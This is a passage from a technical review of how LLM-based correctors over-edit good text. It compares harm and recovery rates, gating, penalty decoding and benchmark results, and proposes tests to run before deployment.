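With only an instruction to make minimal edits, both models made far fewer needless changes but also stopped correcting about 40% of the errors they had been fixing. Their F0.5 scores hardly moved, so anyone who looked only at that number would miss the change. The instruction calls for restraint but doesn't specify which errors matter. Examples restored about half of the recall Claude had lost. The list of error types helped only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, and it slightly lowered the scores of the other five models.

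Karpo and Chernodub found another method by accident. To save time and money, they put several unrelated sentences into one prompt as a numbered list, and the models edited less. With five sentences per prompt, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 57.8% to 61.2%, and its recall rose slightly. Of the changes described here, only this one appears not to increase missed errors, although the result comes from a single run.

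Larger batches can also leave more errors uncorrected. Qwen3-8B left 44% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and 81% when it received 120 at once, the largest batch size. About two thirds of the sentences contain an error, so at least 48% of all the sentences had errors that the model didn't touch at that size. The three strongest models achieved their best F0.5 with batches of 15 sentences. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a longer prompt leaves the model too little attention for optional changes, but they haven't tested this.

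They also had Claude Opus 4.6 improve the prompts. It examined a model's errors, proposed one change at a time, and kept the change if F0.5 rose on the development set. The prompt it produced for Google's models plainly lists what to fix and what to leave alone, and one of its five examples needs no edit. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1-Pro scored 0.783 on the BEA-2019 test, almost level with the 0.787 of Staruch and colleagues' fine-tuned model. The two had practically the same precision, so the difference was that Gemini missed slightly more errors.

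A prompt that works this well for one model can make another miss most errors. When Qwen3-8B received the prompt written for Google's models, its recall fell to 7%, while its precision stayed at 61%. An operator who switched to a cheaper corrector and kept the old prompt could get almost no corrections. Checking a sample of the edits wouldn't reveal the problem, because the few edits the model made would look as good as before.

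### The price in missed errors

Precision and recall make it hard to see what a method gives up for what it gains. It's easier to count edits. If annotators marked 100 errors, a corrector with recall R makes 100 × R right edits, and the number of wrong ones is

wrong edits = 100 × R × (1 − P) / P

where P is its precision. The table uses this formula to compare each restriction with the same model before the restriction. The figures are net changes per 100 marked errors.

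| Restriction | Model and text | Right edits lost | Wrong edits avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping error-free sentences in training | Gemma 2 9B, BEA-2019 | 2 | 12 |
| Adding copied corrections as well | Gemma 2 9B, BEA-2019 | 4 | 4 |
| Tripling the final learning rate | Gemma 2 9B, BEA-2019 | 8 | 13 |
| Raising it from triple to five times | Gemma 2 9B, BEA-2019 | 18 | 10 |
| Voting | Gemma 2 9B, CWEB-G | 12 | 78 |
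| Voting | Gemma 2 9B, BEA-2019 | 4 | 13 |
| Voting | Gemma 3 12B, German essays | 14 | 11 |
| Minimal-edit instruction | Qwen3-8B, BEA-2019 | 19 | 35 |
| Minimal-edit instruction | Claude Opus 4.6, BEA-2019 | 20 | 25 |

Restrictions lose the fewest right edits when they remove a model's worst tendencies. After that, avoiding each further wrong edit means losing more right ones, as the two rows for the learning rate show. How many wrong edits the model made before it was restricted matters as much as the method. Voting avoided 78 wrong edits on CWEB-G because Gemma had been making 153 of them for every 100 real errors.

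Claude's row also shows that its F0.5 score barely changed because about 45% of the edits that the instruction removed were right, which matches Claude's break-even point under F0.5 (0.8 times its score).

The last column probably makes all of these methods look better than they are, because "wrong" there means only that an edit didn't match an annotator's. Labib and colleagues found that about three quarters of GPT-4o's mismatched edits were at least as good as the annotator's version, so a restriction that avoids 13 such edits may prevent only three or four that a reader would object to. For grammar, strict settings may therefore lose real corrections mainly to avoid harmless rephrasing.

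Making a corrector less willing to edit could either help or harm facts and safety. Changing a correct dose to a wrong one adds a dangerous error, but a corrector that edits less might also leave in the advice about bleach and vinegar. A single strict setting would apply the same caution to wording as to facts and safety. Shi and Li's word limits, which depend on the kind of fault, are a small step towards a corrector that rarely changes wording but readily removes dangerous advice.

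## How to test whether a corrector knows when not to edit

Every way of making a corrector more cautious has a setting that an operator must choose, such as a learning rate or a number of votes. To choose it, the operator needs to know how often the corrector damages good drafts and how often it repairs bad ones. Neither F0.5 nor accuracy shows this. For instance, a corrector that repairs 30 drafts and spoils 30 others has the same accuracy as one that changes nothing.

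### Harm rate and recovery rate

Zhang, whose study covers 29 open models revising their own answers, checks whether each answer was right before the revision and whether it was right afterwards. Two rates follow from the counts:

harm rate = right answers made wrong / all answers that were right at first

recovery rate = wrong answers made right / all answers that were wrong at first

Let a be the initial accuracy, h the harm rate and r the recovery rate. Out of N answers, aN are right at first and (1 − a)N are wrong. Revision repairs r(1 − a)N of the wrong ones and spoils haN of the right ones. Subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by N gives

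change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

The harm rate matters more as drafts get better, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. Four of Zhang's results show this effect. GSM8K is a set of school math questions, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Model and task | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
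| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their errors. The larger one made a much smaller share of its right answers wrong, but it still lost accuracy because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones.

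Revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25.5 points, but it also made almost one in five of its right answers wrong. The gain also depends on an unusually low starting accuracy. Tie and colleagues measured the same model at 82% on GSM8K with a standard prompt, so Zhang's set-up probably produced much worse first answers than the model could give. If the model had started at 82% with the same harm and recovery rates, revision would have lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. Those rates would probably change too, but a gain measured on poor drafts doesn't show how revision affects good ones.

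When the upstream model is strong, a corrector can spoil very few good drafts before it does more harm than good. Suppose 950 of 1,000 drafts are right and the corrector repairs 40% of the other 50, or 20 drafts. It does net damage if it spoils more than 20 of the 950 good drafts, a harm rate of about 2.1%. If 99% of the drafts are right, the limit falls to 0.4% at the same repair rate. These limits give equal weight to spoiled and repaired drafts, so an operator who minds spoiled drafts more needs a lower harm rate.

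A corrector that repairs many wrong answers and spoils few right ones can still lower accuracy if most of the answers it receives are already right. Tie and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise a mixture of right and wrong answers to difficult questions. With Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes and answers questions that check the draft, it repaired 41% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. With RARR, the figures were 47% and 4.5%. Tie and colleagues describe the damage as low. But if r is the share of wrong answers repaired and h is the share of right answers spoiled, gains and losses cancel when the initial accuracy equals r / (r + h), which is 84% for Chain-of-Verification and 91% for RARR. Above that accuracy, each method would make the answers worse on average.

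### What a small change in accuracy can hide

Revision hardly changed GSM8K accuracy for two of Zhang's models, for very different reasons. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones, so its total fell only from 1,220 to 1,216 even though revision changed the outcome for 58 questions.

OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before and after correction, with no repairs and no damage. This was mostly because of the program that applied its decisions. The model could keep or change its answer, and the program kept the first answer unless the reply clearly called for a change. The model explicitly chose to keep 869 answers, and the program kept another 432 by default. Someone who saw only the harm rate of zero might credit the model with good judgment in every case. A tester should therefore record whether the corrector chose to leave a draft alone or a program rejected its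 edit.

The rates also depend on the prompt. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers to BoolQ questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and stronger encouragement to switch answers added more errors than repairs. An operator who rewords a corrector's prompt has to measure both rates again.

### Comparing a gate with both fixed policies

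A gate is a detector that decides whether to run the corrector on a given draft. Comparing its results only with the unedited drafts gives it credit for whatever the corrector would have achieved anyway. It also needs a comparison with a policy of correcting everything:

gain over never correcting = (repairs allowed − damage allowed) / N

gain over always correcting = (damage blocked − repairs blocked) / N

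In Zhang's results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, accuracy was 17.4% with no revision, 43.0% with every answer revised, and 43.6% with a gate that blocked some revisions. Revision accounts for nearly all of the gated system's 26-point gain over the first answers. Zhang's counts suggest that the gate blocked 20 harmful changes and 12 useful ones, a net gain of eight answers out of 1,319.

A gate can also look helpful when it is lowering accuracy. On questions about cause and effect, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 66.6% with no revision, 71.3% with a gate and 77.8% when it revised everything. Comparing the gate only with the first answers would show a gain of almost 5 points but miss the 6.5 points lost by not revising everything.

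Correcting everything is not a safer default. It lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 model-task pairs, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

Zhang rightly calls the gate results exploratory. Some earlier versions of the software chose a gate's threshold using the validation data supplied to them, and Zhang could not match every published figure to the settings that produced it. If a threshold was chosen and scored on the same questions, the gate will look better than it would on new ones. The study also leaves out the leading commercial models, so its rates are weak evidence of how those models would behave as correctors.

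### Drafts with nothing to correct

The most direct way to find needless edits is to give a corrector text that has no errors. Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CLFEC* with Chinese professional writing on current affairs, finance, law and medicine. They planted language and factual errors in some paragraphs, left others error-free, and counted edits per 100 characters, which should be zero for the error-free paragraphs.

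The table compares three ways of using two models. One is a plain prompt, another adds a web search before a single round of correction, and the third is an agent that lists suspected faults and then works through them. Recall covers the planted errors in all the paragraphs.

| Model | Method | Edits per 100 characters, no errors | Edits per 100 characters, mixed errors | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
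| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompt | 0.46 | 0.68 | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Search | 1.09 | 0.94 | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent | 0.39 | 0.78 | 70.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | Prompt | 0.33 | 0.64 | 52.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | Search | 0.43 | 0.72 | 68.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | Agent | 0.15 | 0.55 | 59.2% |

With search, DeepSeek changed the clean paragraphs more than the ones with mixed errors. At that rate, a typical paragraph of 466 characters would get about five needless edits. Kai and colleagues observe that models often justify such changes by calling the new wording "more formal" or "more standard".

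The edit rates need to be read alongside the recall column. Switching DeepSeek from search to the agent removed almost two thirds of its needless edits and also raised recall. GLM's agent made the fewest needless edits in the table, but the share of planted errors it corrected was about ten percentage points lower than with search. Judged on edit rate alone, GLM's switch to the agent would look like the better improvement.

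Even a low rate of needless edits can outnumber the useful ones when real errors are rare. Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on two million characters of published professional text and checked the suggestions by hand. Each product found an average of about 4 real errors per 10,000 characters, while the benchmark has 49 per 10,000. GLM's agent, at 0.15 edits per 100 characters, would make about 15 needless edits in 10,000 characters of clean text, or nearly four for every real error the products found. The products surely missed some errors, and the count leaves out punctuation, so the true ratio is probably lower. It would also be lower for unpublished drafts, which would contain more errors. But a corrector that does well on the benchmark could still make mostly needless changes to text that an editor has already checked.

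Translation offers a similar test, because professional translators leave many machine translations unchanged. *LangMark* (2025) contains about 207,000 machine translations of English marketing text into seven languages, each with a linguist's corrected version. It scores a model on whether it edits the same translations as the linguist:

precision = translations that both changed / translations the model changed

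recall = translations that both changed / translations the linguist changed

These measures count whole translations, whereas precision and recall in grammar correction count individual edits. Among the 2024 models tested, GPT-4o was cautious, with high precision and low recall, and its output was closer to the linguists' versions than the unedited translations were in six of the seven languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the translations that needed work but also changed many that didn't. In all seven languages, its output was further from the linguists' versions than the unedited translations were.

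Neither measure accounts for what the model changed. A model that replaces one mistranslation with another gets full credit for recognizing that the text needed editing, so a tester also has to score the corrected text.

A corrector's precision should be compared with the precision of flagging every sentence. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, asked GPT-5.2 whether each of 200 literary sentences, machine-translated into Sinhala, contained a genuine error. It flagged 192, and translators had changed 75% of those. Flagging every sentence would have scored 73%, because translators had changed 73% of the whole sample. GPT-5.2 flagged 48 of the 54 sentences the translators left alone. Its edits to the flagged sentences raised the translation edit rate against the translators' versions from 28.8 to 36.8 (lower is better). OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, and a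 newer model might choose better.

### Making edits steadily more expensive

A corrector that does worse than the unedited text may have learned no useful edits at all, or it may have learned some that are outweighed by needless ones. Wijesiri and colleagues devised a way to tell these apart without retraining the model. They first fine-tuned models on translators' corrections, then penalised every departure from the draft and made the penalty stronger from one run to the next. At each step the model chooses its next token using adjusted probabilities:

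adjusted probability ∝ p × exp(−λ × d)

Here p is the model's own probability for a token, and d is 0 if that token occurs near the same place in the draft and 1 if it doesn't. When λ is 0, the model edits freely. When λ is 2, a token that isn't in that part of the draft keeps about 14% of its weight. With a large enough λ, the model normally copies the draft.

The tester plots the error at each value of λ and compares it with the error of the unedited text. If the corrector's error falls below that of the unedited text, the model has learned some useful edits, and the penalty has filtered out enough bad edits for the useful ones to outweigh the rest. If the corrector's error only falls to the same level as the model stops editing, switching the corrector off would work just as well.

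These are the results for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, as translation edit rates.

| Translation | Unedited | Free editing | Best result with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala, literature | 24.98 | 25.84 | 24.96 |
| Sinhala, Wikipedia | 14.89 | 14.88 | 14.45 |
| Sinhala, poor machine translation | 59.19 | 56.89 | 55.21 |
| Marathi | 22.93 | 22.24 | 21.73 |
| Tamil, news | 20.57 | 21.77 | 20.68 |
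| Tamil, news, poor machine translation | 47.54 | 50.90 | 47.72 |

On the literary text, the best result was indistinguishable from leaving the text unedited. On Wikipedia text, free editing seemed to achieve nothing, but a moderate penalty on edits led to a small improvement. On the poor Sinhala translations, the model helped even without the penalty, and adding it nearly doubled the benefit.

Comparing the edited text with the unedited baseline matters more than the shape of the curve, though Wijesiri and colleagues pay most attention to the shape. They take a U shape, in which error falls and then rises again as λ grows, as a sign of useful edits. The curve in the last row is U-shaped, and they present it as matching the success on poor Sinhala translations, but its lowest point is still slightly worse than the unedited text.

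Draft quality doesn't fully explain which texts benefit from editing, since the Marathi translations were about as good as the literary Sinhala ones. Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that translators corrected the literary text inconsistently, so the model had no stable rule to learn. About half of the changes in a sample of that text were matters of taste, but the share was almost the same for Wikipedia, where editing helped. Removing the stylistic examples from the training data also didn't fix the problem. They acknowledge that their evidence for inconsistency as the cause is only suggestive.

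The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. An operator without that access could vary something else that controls caution, such as the number of votes an edit needs, and look for the same dip below the unedited text's score. The operator could also vary the setting that Ji and colleagues use to steer Aligner between copying and correcting.

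### Binary collapse and misplaced confidence

On the literary text, Gemma mostly either copied the draft or made the wrong edit, a pattern Wijesiri and colleagues call binary collapse. In a sample of 200 sentences, the model copied 143 and matched the translator's version in only eight, seven of which were punctuation fixes. The paper gives the number of sampled sentences that needed editing as 200 in one place and 146 in another, so some of the copying may have been right. Across the whole literary test set, the model edited 24% of the sentences, and on average its edits moved them further from the translator's version.

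In one case, the model changed a correct "I must buy you" in the machine translation to "I will buy you". In another, the translator had adjusted a pronoun and a verb, but the model left both alone and turned the word for "cobra's" into a non-word.

One remedy is to accept only the edits the model is confident about. Wijesiri and colleagues sorted the tokens in Gemma's output by comparing them with the draft and the translator's version.

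| What the model did | Share of tokens | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Copied correctly | 64.5% | 0.95 |
| Copied where the translator made a change | 29.0% | 0.95 |
| Made a needless edit | 5.2% | 0.80 |
| Made a correct edit | 1.2% | 0.81 |

The model assigned as high a probability to its needless edits as to its correct ones, and as high a probability to copying an error as to copying correct text. Keeping only edits with a probability above 0.9 would have slightly increased the number of needless edits per correct edit, from about 4.3 to about 4.7, because 59% of the needless edits passed that threshold, compared with 55% of the correct ones.

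They found the same problem when they relaxed the penalty wherever the model's confidence was high. On the literary text, the plain penalty gave an error of 24.98, while three confidence-based versions gave errors between 25.3 and 25.7. The plain penalty also did better on Marathi and on poor Sinhala translations, where the model did make useful edits. Robinson's filter for English grammar used a confidence threshold with more success, although it also limited the length of each edit. An operator can't assume that confidence separates good edits from bad ones and has to test this for each corrector.

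Before they used the penalty, Wijesiri and colleagues tried three changes to training. All three left the literary text worse than the unedited translation, which had an error of 24.98. Ordinary fine-tuning had given an error of 25.84.

The first, hidden state anchoring, discouraged the model's internal representation of the draft from drifting during training. The error rate averaged 25.6 but varied considerably between training runs. The second added a label to each draft saying whether it needed no edit, a minor edit or a major one. Even when the model received the true label for every test sentence, the error rate rose to 27.3, partly because the model kept editing sentences labelled as needing no edit.

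In the third, the model had to predict the label itself before editing. This made it edit more, and the error rose to 29.6. About 21% of the sentences needed a minor edit, but the model gave that label to only 0.1% of them and labelled 82% as needing a major edit.

All these figures treat one translator's version as the right answer, so, like grammar scores, they penalize valid rewording. They also count a translator's optional changes as errors the model missed. Nobody rated the model's output directly, so the results are stronger evidence that confidence failed to predict the translators' choices than that every unmatched edit did harm.

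### A test to run before deployment

An operator could combine these methods in one test. The test set should contain drafts from the upstream model the corrector will work with, with roughly the usual proportion of faulty ones. Suppose a corrector repairs 60% of faulty drafts and spoils 5% of good ones. It raises accuracy by 27.5 points on a test set where half the drafts are faulty, but lowers it by 1.75 points on real drafts if only 5% of them are faulty.

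If a realistic set contains too few faulty drafts to measure recovery well, the tester can collect more, measure the rates for faulty and correct drafts separately, and weight them by the true initial accuracy. The extra faulty drafts should come from the same upstream model, since planted errors may be easier to find. Scoring each passage makes sense for long documents, because a report with one wrong figure is mostly good text.

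Some of the good drafts should look suspicious. For a safety corrector, these could be harmless answers about storing medicines or recognising an overdose. For a factual corrector, they could be true statements that an unreliable web page contradicts.

Every comparison should include the unedited drafts as a baseline. If 95% of drafts are already good, doing nothing scores 95%, so a corrector that scores 94% has made the drafts worse overall. Tests of a gate, which decides which drafts to correct, should also include the results of correcting every draft.

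The tester should report harm and recovery separately, and the number of drafts behind each. Small samples can't show that a harm rate is low enough. If a corrector spoils 1 of 100 good drafts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%, so the true rate could be above or below a limit of 2.1%. If it spoils 10 of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 0.5% and 1.8%. For prose, people would have to judge whether each change to a good draft damaged it or merely reworded it. Counting both is useful because harmless rewording still gives a reviewer more to check.

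A further step, offered here as a proposal, is to run the corrector again on its own output. If c is the corrector and y is a draft, a corrector that knows when to stop should usually satisfy

c(c(y)) = c(y)

Suppose a corrector's first pass changes the Eiffel Tower's date from 1899 to 1889, and a second pass, run on the corrected text, changes "finished" to "completed". The second change is needless, and a tester can find it by comparing the two outputs, without a reference answer. People then have to read only the drafts that changed on the second pass.

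The closest evidence comes from Kai and colleagues, who compared one round of correction with two, the first for language and the second for facts. With GLM-4.7, the second round left recall almost unchanged at 69%, but precision fell from 63% to 49%. They attribute part of the loss to over-editing that built up over the two rounds. But the rounds had different instructions, so this isn't quite the same test.

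Some second-pass edits will be real repairs. A corrector might fix a clinic's closing time on the first pass and then, on the second, fix advice that depends on that time, so someone has to judge a sample of the changes. A stable output can also be wrong, since a corrector that mistakenly changes 1899 to 1879 may leave 1879 alone on later passes. A corrector that never edits anything gets a perfect score, so the result means little without the recovery rate.
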